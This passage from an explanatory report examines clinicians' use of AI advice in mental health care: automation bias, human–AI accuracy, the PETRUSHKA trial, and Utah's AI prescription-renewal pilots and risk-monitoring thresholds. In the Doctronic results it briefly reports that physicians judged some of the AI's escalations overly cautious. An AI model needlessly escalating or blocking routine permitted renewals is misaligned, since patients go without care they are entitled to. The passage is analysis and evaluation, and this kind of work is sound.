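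- a placebo explanation, which said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes
- a feature-based explanation, which listed four items in the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction
- a heuristic explanation, which gave experts' rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

| What the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
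| No advice | 0.357 |
| Correct advice | 0.384 |
| Incorrect advice | 0.299 |
| Incorrect advice with a feature-based explanation | 0.262 |

Incorrect advice clearly lowered the clinicians' average score, while the small gain from correct advice could have been due to chance. The loss was about twice the gain, but the clinicians saw twice as many correct recommendations as incorrect ones, so the two effects cancelled out. Their average across all cases with advice was 0.356, almost exactly the same as without it. If the advice had been right nine times out of ten, the same effects would have raised the average by less than 0.02.

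The score was lowest with the feature-based explanation, perhaps because true facts about the patient made a bad recommendation look well founded. But the explanation may have done little harm, since the score for incorrect advice without an explanation was 0.298 and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. The clinicians' confidence hardly changed, whether the advice was correct, incorrect or absent. Denise's doctor might therefore feel no less confident when a recommendation had misled her.

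### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation when the evidence or one's own judgement should have led one to reject it. The drop after incorrect advice fits this definition. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a larger effect from a randomised study of 457 clinicians, in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

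People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. In the antidepressant experiment, a clinician who followed every recommendation would have had an average score of 0.667, nearly twice the group's. But the clinicians had little reason to trust the recommendations that much, because Jacobs and colleagues labelled each one as coming from a different model, so nobody could learn how reliable any model was.

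In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers in Kenyan clinics to treat real patients with or without an LLM built into the medical record. Clinical officers qualify to treat patients with a three-year diploma. The LLM commented automatically while the officer wrote up the visit, and raised a red alert when it classed something in the record as wrong or harmful. Officers were free to ignore its comments and alerts.

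A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of these red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Reasons missing from the record, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test, may explain some of these responses but are unlikely to explain most of them.

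*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) describes an earlier study of the tool in the same clinics, when the officer had to press a button to get a list of possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of them ended up in the final notes. So clinicians in this network rejected much good advice and also let through more than half of the harmful advice that reviewers found.

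The randomised trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of those whose officer had the LLM and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the estimate favoured the LLM, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Officers with the LLM recorded appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often. Most of the patients had infections, so the trial is better evidence of how busy clinicians handle advice than of its value in mental health care.

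### When a person and an AI do better together

A clinician working with an AI can do better than the clinician would alone, but worse than the AI would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23.

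A person and an AI working together were more accurate than either alone when the person was the better of the two, but less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in both of which the AI was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer.

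Suppose Denise's doctor makes the right choice for 80 out of 100 patients and an AI does so for 85. Both are right about 70 patients, and both give the same wrong answer for five. They disagree about the other 25, of whom the AI is right about 15 and the doctor about 10. The doctor has the final say, so the result depends on how she settles these disagreements.

| How she settles the 25 disagreements | Accepts the AI's right answer (out of 15) | Keeps her own right answer (out of 10) | Right in total (out of 100) |
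|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Is good at telling who is right | 12 | 8 | 90 |
| Is poor at telling who is right | 8 | 5 | 83 |

To beat the AI, she has to decide at least 16 of the 25 cases correctly. She loses some of the ten cases in the third column to automation bias, and some of the 15 in the second by rejecting good advice. Her best possible total also depends on how much her mistakes overlap with the AI's. If the AI had been right about every patient the doctor got right, plus five more, she could not have raised the total above 85 however well she chose.

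Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options, such as which drug to prescribe. They seemed to do better together when the task was to create something, such as a piece of writing, although there were too few of these tasks to be sure. HAILEY's results fit this pattern, but Sharma and colleagues did not test what HAILEY would have written alone, so they could not say whether the supporters added anything to it.

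Most of those experiments predate today's LLMs, and the newer evidence is thin. Wang and colleagues found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with LLMs. In the two that measured combined scores for diagnosis and management, clinicians with an LLM scored about five percentage points higher. But the result of a further study could plausibly range from 32 points worse to 41 points better. The clinicians saved no time overall.

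*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to an LLM scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74%. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. This is a weaker reason to remove the physician than it appears, because whoever writes such a case has already decided which facts to include, whereas with Denise somebody first has to find out that she has stopped sleeping.

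### Choosing an antidepressant with the patient

The best evidence that such advice can help patients in mental health care comes from PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool for choosing antidepressants. The clinician and patient use it together in about three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026). The patient ranks the side effects she most wants to avoid. Denise, who has prediabetes, might put weight gain first. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* explains that the tool combines the patient's ranking with her clinical details to produce a ranked list of drugs, which she and the clinician discuss before making the final choice. Its predictions draw on 130 clinical trials and the records of more than 25 million English primary care patients, according to *Extending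 the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility*.

The trial randomised 540 adults with depression in Britain, Brazil and Canada to PETRUSHKA or usual care. After eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 27% of the usual-care group, so about ten patients would have to use the tool for one more to still be taking the drug at that point. In the PETRUSHKA group, 9% had stopped because of side effects, compared with 16% in the usual-care group.

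Staying on a drug helps only if the drug works. After 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group scored about two points lower than the comparison group on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. But fewer than half of the participants supplied that score, and the difference could be misleading if people who were doing badly dropped out more often from one group. Patients and clinicians also knew which group each patient was in, which may have influenced both the decision to stay on a drug and the questionnaire answers.

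The trial also does not show how much the algorithm contributed. Being asked about side effects may itself make patients more willing to put up with the drug they are prescribed. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, acknowledges this in ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA tool improves antidepressant continuation* and says that the next study will be double-blind to separate the two effects. One way to do this would be to ask all patients for their preferences, then use the algorithm's ranking in half of the consultations and a standard list in the same format in the other half.

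Oxford calls PETRUSHKA the first clinical prediction tool in mental health to have proved effective. Delgadillo's algorithm for allocating therapy in England could arguably be called the first instead, although more of its patients also received psychotherapy. Cipriani is more cautious about wider use, and in ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA tool improves antidepressant persistence* he warns against trusting any such tool automatically, especially for patients unlike those whose data went into the model.

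PETRUSHKA had different results from the antidepressant experiment, and it also gave the advice a second check by involving the patient. A patient who has just ranked possible side effects can object if the first drug on the list causes the one she fears most, but she is less likely to notice if the advice overlooks her heart disease.

### Designs meant to protect judgement

Designers have tried to help professionals use AI advice without being led by it, for example by having clinicians record their own view before they see the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, compared this order with its reverse. In both versions, the software also summarised where the clinician and the AI agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who gave their view first averaged 82% on diagnostic cases, and those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, a difference that could be chance.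 Both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, who scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%.

The trial therefore offers no evidence that clinicians are more accurate when they make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Doing so does leave a record of their initial judgement, which a service needs to find out whether the advice improves or worsens their decisions.

Another approach is to show how certain the AI is. Across the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, this made no significant difference. A confidence figure can help only if it drops when the advice is likely to be wrong. In the antidepressant experiment, every top recommendation, including those the experts had rated as poor, came with a predicted 70% to 80% chance that the patient would stay on the drug for at least three months.

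Software can also withhold advice where it is weak. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2023 study in which selectively suppressing recommendations reduced automation bias. The clinician then has to think for herself in the cases where the AI is most likely to mislead her, but the software must be able to recognise those cases. If Denise's heart disease is missing from her record, a model that would have withheld its recommendation for a patient with heart disease will recommend venlafaxine.

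Explanations have often failed to help when people don't learn whether the AI's advice was right. They did not help in the antidepressant experiment or on average in Vaccaro's analysis, and in the study of 457 clinicians, explanations shown as marked-up images did not significantly protect people from the biased AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Of the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis, they found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations without this feedback, the person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, but when people had both, the combination tended to do better, though the estimate was uncertain. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences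 between the experiments could explain the pattern.

If Berger and colleagues are right, it is hard for clinicians to learn when to trust an AI in mental health care. A psychiatrist who overrides an AI's drug recommendation may wait six weeks to see whether the chosen drug works. Even if the patient improves, the recommended drug might have worked too, or the improvement might be due to the change of season. Practice cases with known answers would give faster feedback. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend testing how users respond to incorrect advice before a system goes live, and this test could also train clinicians if they saw their results.

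Dividing the task in advance, so that the software handles only the parts it does best, might work even better. Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that tried this, with promising but inconclusive results. With PETRUSHKA, the software could predict side effects while the doctor and patient decide how much each one matters.

### Utah's guidance to therapists

In April 2025, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists*, which advises licensed professionals. It covers risk assessment, diagnosis, session notes, treatment plans, monitoring of therapists' performance, and chatbots that therapists recommend to their patients. It does not cover apps that people use without a therapist, and its definition of a therapist excludes unlicensed health coaches.

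The letter recommends that therapists explain a tool's benefits, risks and data handling, and obtain the patient's informed consent. They should disclose when AI has contributed to a document or message, and review generated text thoroughly before it enters the record. They should keep "reasonable doubt" about any diagnosis or treatment an AI proposes, and check its outputs more often when the risks are higher. Supervisors should have the same doubt about AI-generated assessments of their students.

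To show therapists what to look for, the letter describes three ways in which AI tools fail:

- The tool may have learned a false pattern. If its training data included many women aged 20 to 40 with postnatal depression, it might suggest that diagnosis for a 28-year-old who has never been pregnant.
- A therapist may use the tool for something it was not built to do. A program trained to summarise therapy sessions can produce a plausible summary of a patient's medical record that leaves out critical information.
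- The right answer may depend on facts about the patient that nobody gave the tool.

These examples are useful because a therapist can check for each one, which is easier than acting on general doubt. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning followed the recommendation only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar with it. Yet accuracy fell slightly as familiarity rose. The letter's call for continuing education about AI is sensible, but education that only makes therapists more sceptical could lead them to reject more good advice.

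The letter also places much of the work on individual therapists, though their employers decide how much time they have for it. According to recent work on oversight that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, a clinician also needs the knowledge, attention and authority to intervene.

### Loss of skill

Professionals who rely on AI for a long time may become less able to work without it. The American Academy's report cites surveys in which mental health professionals worry about this deskilling and about algorithmic guidance replacing clinical judgement. Those surveys record opinions, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin list deskilling among the long-term effects that researchers have not yet measured well.

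Performance with a tool does not show how skilled someone is without it. About 70% of the peer supporters who tried HAILEY said they felt more confident about providing support afterwards. They may have learned from its suggestions, but the experiment did not end with a round of unaided replies, so it could not show whether they had become more empathic writers or had only had help with ten replies. A test of skill loss would measure clinicians before they start using a tool and again several months later with the tool switched off, and compare them with colleagues who had never used it.

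Advice from software can also displace other ways of learning. In Delgadillo's trial, the clinicians without the algorithm may have learned something from the extra time they spent consulting colleagues. The risk is probably greatest for trainees, who have no earlier skill to fall back on. Utah's letter tells educators to put learning ahead of technological convenience. A training clinic could do this by having students write their own assessment of a patient before reading the AI's.

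Even a modest loss of skill would weaken the doctor's role as a check on the AI. In the example of 100 patients, she was right about ten whom the AI got wrong. If she could no longer get five of those right, her own accuracy would fall from 80% to 75%, and the best that she and the AI could achieve together would fall from 95% to 90%. Her results with the AI might hardly change at first, particularly if she already followed its advice most of the time. To notice the change, a service would have to look at some cases she decided without the AI.

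## Prescription renewal: handing over a decision in stages

Denise's doctor chose her antidepressant, perhaps with software ranking the options. Once the drug works, her prescription has to be renewed, and Utah has begun to let AI systems take over renewals. At first a clinician approves every case. The AI gains authority as it reaches set levels of concordance, the share of cases in which a reviewing clinician agrees with its decision.

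American law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state can set a rule aside for one company for up to 12 months and extend the term twice. The office calls this regulatory mitigation and says it isn't an endorsement. Doctronic, a health technology company, has an agreement covering about 190 common medicines, and its pilot has produced the first results. Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, has an agreement covering only psychiatric medicines.

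### The Legion Health agreement

Legion's AI may renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, but it may not start a new drug, switch drugs or change the dose. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) lists 13 medicines that the AI may renew. Most are antidepressants, such as sertraline, fluoxetine and bupropion, but they also include buspirone and hydroxyzine, which doctors use for anxiety. The agreement excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines and other sedatives, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate, and any drug that needs a new blood test or heart tracing for safe renewal.

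These exclusions fit the office's stated principle of demanding more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Lithium can poison a patient whose blood level nobody has checked. If a patient has taken sertraline safely for a year, an unnecessary extra month is usually easier to put right than lithium poisoning.

Patients must be in Utah and stable on their medicine. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* adds that they must have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year and must have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist. Someone who gets her antidepressant from a family doctor would apparently not qualify. Fox News' *AI chatbots refilling psych meds sparks debate* reports that a recent dose change also rules a patient out.

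Suppose that Denise does qualify. The chatbot tells her that it is an AI, and she opts in. It then asks about her symptoms, side effects and any suicidal thoughts. It has to pass her request to a clinician if it finds:

- signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- signs of mania or hypomania, which are states of abnormally high mood and energy
- pregnancy or a related change
- severe side effects or worsening symptoms
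- a mismatch in her identity or her prescription.

Denise can ask for a person at any point, and her pharmacist can also send the case to one. Urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, a request the AI escalates on Friday evening could arrive as late as Wednesday evening. A patient with suicidal thoughts would need another way to get help in the meantime.

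The Utah Department of Commerce sets out the three stages of the handover.

| Requests | When a clinician reviews them | Concordance needed to move on | Who authorises the renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Above 98% | The clinician |
| Next 1,000 | Afterwards | Above 99% | The AI |
| All later requests | Monthly random samples, with audits after incidents | No further stage | The AI |

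A clinician reads every case in both of the first two stages, so the workload hardly changes between them. But from the 251st request onwards the human is on the loop, reading each case after the AI has renewed the prescription, so Denise may have taken the tablets before a clinician notices that the AI should not have renewed them.

Reports in the spring gave April as Legion's launch date, but on 2 December 2026 the company still planned to launch by the end of the year, according to Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*.

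### What the thresholds can establish

Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250 to get above 98% agreement, and at most nine in 1,000 to get above 99%.

With numbers this small, an AI could pass or fail the first stage by chance. An AI that clinicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run would still have about a one-in-eight chance of passing. One that they would disagree with only 1% of the time would fail about once in nine attempts. The second stage would almost certainly catch the weaker system, because 1,000 requests would produce about 30 disagreements. By then, though, any renewals among those 30 would already have gone to a pharmacy.

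If Legion completes both stages without serious harm to any patient, the true rate of harm could still be above zero, as in the ChatMind trial, which reported no safety incidents. Statisticians estimate the upper limit with the rule of three. If each case has a probability *p* of serious harm, the chance of *n* cases with none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so any rate up to 3/*n* is reasonably compatible with seeing no serious harm in *n* cases. For 1,250 cases, the limit is 3/1,250, or 0.24%. In a service with 100,000 renewals a year, that would mean up to 240 people seriously harmed.

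Even this limit is too low for the AI acting alone. A clinician could have stopped a bad renewal among the first 250, so only the next 1,000 cases test the AI by itself, and they give a limit of 0.3%. The limit also depends on someone finding out about every harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report only those bad outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware". If half of all harms went unnoticed, the limit would double to 0.6%. It would take about 30,000 cases with no serious harm to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

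### Doctronic's first results

Doctronic's system confirms a patient's identity, asks about her medical history and checks her prescription against a national pharmacy database. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the request needs more attention, the chatbot transfers her to a doctor at Doctronic's own telehealth service (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

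The state published five months of results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new lab work. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information about the remaining 9%. A second physician then reviewed those. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Out of 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

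| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither agreed on the information available | 2 |
| Escalated | Physician agreed | 19 |
| Escalated | Physician thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The 97% figure deserves less weight than the 91%. Only the disputed cases went to a second physician, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician might have questioned some of the 66 renewals the first one approved.

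The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company gains if its AI moves to the next phase. The state has started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The figures it reports don't separate psychiatric medicines, which are on Doctronic's list, from other medicines.

Legion will need much higher agreement. At 91%, 250 recommendations would produce 22 or 23 disagreements, and even at 97% they would produce seven or eight, while Legion is allowed at most four. Doctronic may not deserve much blame for its disagreements, since no system can match every physician if physicians differ among themselves. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another.

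If clinicians reviewing psychiatric renewals agree with each other only about nine times in ten, Legion's AI could exceed 98% agreement with them in only a few ways. Its cases could be easier, it could escalate anything doubtful, or the clinicians could defer to it more than they would to a colleague. Such deference would be automation bias, and it would raise agreement just as much as good decisions would. Legion could check for it by having some reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer.

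Concordance on one task is also weak evidence of concordance on another. Before the launch, Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Agreement was lower on real renewals, although they seem simpler.

### Where the Doctronic pilot stands

Doctronic's pilot also has three phases. In the first, physicians approve every renewal; in the second, they review the AI's decisions soon after it issues them; and in the third, they check random samples. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. At that rate, if a service made 1,000 renewals a month and two were wrong, it would miss both errors in about four months out of five.

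Seven months into the programme, Doctronic was still in the first phase. In July the company had expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The state had meanwhile made the move harder. The original agreement allowed the whole list to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250, and the office still has to approve the change. (Becker's Hospital Review had reported a separate count for each class from the start.)

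The new rule is an improvement because 250 prescriptions across 191 drugs average fewer than two per drug, so the AI could have gained authority over antidepressants largely on its record with blood pressure tablets. Legion has a milder version of the same problem. Its list has at least 13 drugs, so its first stage will provide at most about 19 requests per drug on average, and probably far fewer for the less common ones.

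The state also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. Doctronic's term ran from October 2025 to October 2026, and any continuation requires a new decision by the office. As of late October, the office had not recorded an extension or a move to the second phase in its published answers.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. An outside security test had found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to ordinary users. The office had scheduled most measurements of benefits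 for later phases, so it did not yet have robust evidence of them.

### Agreement and outcomes

A reviewing physician judges a renewal from the information the AI has gathered. Suppose Denise tells the chatbot that she feels fine, although she has begun skipping tablets because they upset her stomach. The AI recommends renewal, and the physician reads the same answers and agrees. Despite this perfect concordance, Denise goes on without proper treatment for another three months.

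Disagreement can be equally uninformative. If a physician asks for a blood test and the result is normal, concordance falls even though the AI's renewal would have done no harm. Each disagreement also lowers the percentage by the same amount, whether it concerns an old lab result or a missed suicidal thought.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents doctors of internal medicine, also argued in a 25 June letter to Utah's medical board that concordance alone can't establish that a tool is safe for independent use. It said an evaluation should also examine whether the AI misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies refills, or serves some patient groups worse than others. The college wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on these questions before any AI renews prescriptions without a physician's approval.

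A randomised trial could provide some of this evidence. Researchers could assign stable patients to AI renewal or to their clinic's usual process, then count days without medicine, relapses, hospital visits and side effects discovered late over the following year. The comparison matters because clinics make mistakes too, and a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of tablets. Concordance can't detect that harm either, because it measures only whether two reviewers would have made the same choice, not how long the patient waited.

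### Whether a refill is a new clinical decision

The sharpest objection came from doctors on the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, which they had learned of only after it went live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, checking for side effects and new drug interactions and confirming that the medicine still works. Without that, they said, patients could stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years.

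The state replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It added that the AI must check for side effects, interactions and allergies, and whether the drug is still working. Patients must see a physician at regular intervals, in person or by video or phone. The state invited the board to review the results and later set up a joint working group with it.

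Both sides accept that a renewal involves reassessment, but they disagree about who can do it. The AI's checklist covers almost everything in the board's letter except adjusting the dose, which the AI may not do. A checklist is probably enough for Denise if nothing has changed. It is weaker when something has changed that she hasn't connected with the drug, such as slow weight gain, which matters because she has prediabetes. A doctor who knows her might ask about it, although a hurried one might approve the refill without asking anything.

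The state's strongest point is that a physician checks every case, but that applies only to the first phase, and the pilot is meant to find out whether the check can be removed. The state therefore needs the pilot's results to answer the board about the later phases. The American College of Physicians asked the board to oppose the transition until independent evidence supports it. Under that position, the pilot could continue with full review, and the state would lose little except time.

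It is also disputed who is accountable for a renewal that no physician has read. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, finds the Doctronic contract unclear about the company's accountability if an error injures a patient, according to TechTarget. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that a licensed physician's name is on every order, that companies must insure themselves or carry malpractice cover, and that patients keep all their legal remedies. But in the later phases, the physician may have approved only the protocol that the AI follows, so her name could be on a decision she learned about only after it went wrong.

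Mello also warns of scope creep, in which later changes to a tool don't get the scrutiny the original received, as happened with Tessa. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, has said the company can tune its system to approve more renewals, in response to the physicians who found it overly cautious. The state says it is in no hurry for that. If Doctronic loosens the system, its earlier concordance will apply to a version patients no longer use, and physicians should resume approving each case until the new version has its own record.

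### Access and honest answers

Utah's main argument for the Legion pilot is that it would improve access to care. The Utah Department of Commerce says that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care, and that automating routine renewals would free clinicians for patients with greater needs. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, says that obstacles to getting a prescription account for about 30% of the problem of patients not taking their medicines.

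Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, doubts that the benefit will be as large as supporters expect. Fox News reports his view that patients must be stable and already in care to qualify, so the service does nothing directly for people who can't find a psychiatrist. It could still help them indirectly by freeing clinicians' time. If a clinician spends six minutes on each renewal, automating 1,000 of them would free 100 hours, enough for 100 one-hour first appointments. But clinicians must review all of Legion's first 1,250 requests, so they won't save that time until the third stage, and it will help new patients only if clinics use it to see them. Existing patients are more certain to benefit, because they would be less likely to run out of tablets while waiting for a reply.

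Kious's other main doubt is whether patients will give the chatbot reliable answers. They may not recognise a side effect, may answer inaccurately, or may say whatever gets them the refill. Denise has four tablets left and knows that her request will go to a queue if she admits to having dark thoughts. She has a reason to answer "no", because missing a dose seems to her the more immediate problem.

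Denise could also mislead a doctor over the phone for the same reason, but a doctor has a better chance of hearing her hesitate and asking again. The required check-ins with a clinician offer some protection if they are frequent enough. Legion could reduce the temptation to lie by giving patients with a worrying answer a few days' supply, where that is safe, while a clinician gets in touch, so that Denise would lose nothing by telling the truth. Even a short supply could be dangerous for someone at risk of overdose, so a clinician would have to authorise it quickly.

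### Taking authority back

Utah is extending the approach beyond renewals. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on 6 October that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state's list of pilots now includes Nolla Health, whose AI may diagnose mild acne and prescribe skin treatments. Such pilots begin with two physicians approving every prescription. A company can apply to move to the next stage after hundreds of cases with at least 95% concordance. That bar is lower than Legion's even though the AI is starting a treatment, but a wrong acne cream is usually less dangerous than a wrong decision about an antidepressant.

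The rules for these pilots are stricter than a concordance threshold in two other ways. The AI must not have missed any "hard stop", a condition that requires it to block or escalate a case, so a good average can't make up for a dangerous miss. A severe adverse event also pauses the AI's authority and returns every case to physician review. Both rules would suit psychiatric renewals. Under the second rule, if a patient attempted suicide a week after Legion's AI renewed her prescription, clinicians would immediately take back all renewals, without first having to prove that the AI was at fault.

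## Monitoring AI conversations and escalating risk to a person

Legion's chatbot asks about a fixed set of dangers before it renews a prescription, and the request goes to a clinician if an answer is worrying. In an open conversation, a patient can mention a danger at any point and in any words. Halfway through a complaint about her shifts, Denise might write that her family would be better off without her. Software has to pick that message out of thousands before a person can act on it.

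### Setting the threshold

Monitoring software examines each message, usually together with earlier ones, and estimates how likely the writer is to be in danger. If the estimate exceeds a threshold that people have set in advance, the software escalates the conversation. It can also follow fixed rules, such as always escalating when Denise asks for a person.

A service can compare thresholds by their expected loss, which is the average harm and cost per conversation:

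expected loss = K × A + E × (H + C)

- K is the share of conversations that the AI keeps.
- A is the average loss in those conversations, mostly from dangers the software missed.
- E is the share that the software escalates, so K and E add up to 1.
- H is the average loss that remains in escalated conversations after a person takes over, since people can't prevent every harm.
- C is the cost of one review, including the clinician's time and the disruption to the patient.

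Lowering the threshold for escalation means the AI handles fewer dangerous conversations alone, but clinicians have more to review. Escalating a conversation is worthwhile if the probability of serious danger, multiplied by the harm a person would prevent, exceeds the burden of a review. If finding one serious case is worth 400 reviews, the software should escalate any conversation with more than a 1 in 400 chance of serious danger. A service that escalates only above 5% values finding a serious case at no more than 20 reviews. At ten minutes each, those reviews take a little over three hours of a clinician's time, and few services would publicly defend valuing a serious case so low.

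### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations and 500 of them involve serious risk, a base rate of 0.5%. The monitor flags 90% of the serious cases (its sensitivity), so it finds 450 and misses 50. It correctly does not flag 95% of the other 99,500 conversations (its specificity), but the remaining 5% produce 4,975 false alarms. Only 450 of the 5,425 alerts, or about 8%, are real (the positive predictive value), so a clinician who reviews them will find a serious case in about one of every 12.

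The table adds two other thresholds for the same invented service, assuming ten minutes per review.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 99% | 350 | 150 | 995 | 26% | 224 |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 450 | 50 | 4,975 | 8% | 904 |
| Low | 98% | 80% | 490 | 10 | 19,900 | 2% | 3,398 |

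Suppose the loss is 1 point for each review, 500 for each missed serious case and 100 for each serious case that reaches a person. At the middle threshold, reviews add 5,425 points, missed cases 25,000 and cases that reach a person 45,000. The expected loss is then 0.75 points per conversation, compared with 1.11 at the high threshold and 0.74 at the low one.

The low threshold is barely better than the middle one, because finding 40 more serious cases takes almost 15,000 more reviews. The calculation also assumes that clinicians respond equally well to nearly four times as many alerts. If the longer queue raised the loss in each found case from 100 to 110 points, the loss under the low threshold would be 0.79 points per conversation, and the middle one would be better. A service therefore needs to know how many clinicians will be on duty before it can choose a sensible threshold.

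The share of alerts that are real depends as much on how common serious risk is among users as on the software. If the same monitor served only patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, and 5% of their conversations involved serious risk, almost half of its alerts would be real.

### Predicting suicide from health records

A conversation monitor checks what someone has just written for signs of danger. Other software uses health records to estimate who is likely to attempt suicide in the coming weeks or months. This is harder, because people at risk may not have told anyone. But health services have used such predictions for years, and researchers have studied what clinicians did after an alert.

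*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, depending on the outcome and the type of study. The paper then calculated how a slightly better algorithm would perform in different groups over a year. In the general population, about 0.1% of its alerts for suicide would be correct. Among people treated in hospital for self-harm, 17% of its alerts for suicide and 66% of its alerts for repeated self-harm would be correct.

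Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding which patients get treatment. Their argument is strongest where a patient classed as low risk would lose care. A false alarm does less harm if it leads only to a few questions from a clinician already seeing the patient.

### Pop-ups and passive alerts at Vanderbilt

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested this use in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. The clinics did not screen every patient for suicide risk, although some patients, such as those with Huntington's disease, are at higher risk. When a patient checked in, a model estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. The estimate reached the 2% alert threshold in 596 of 7,732 visits (8%).

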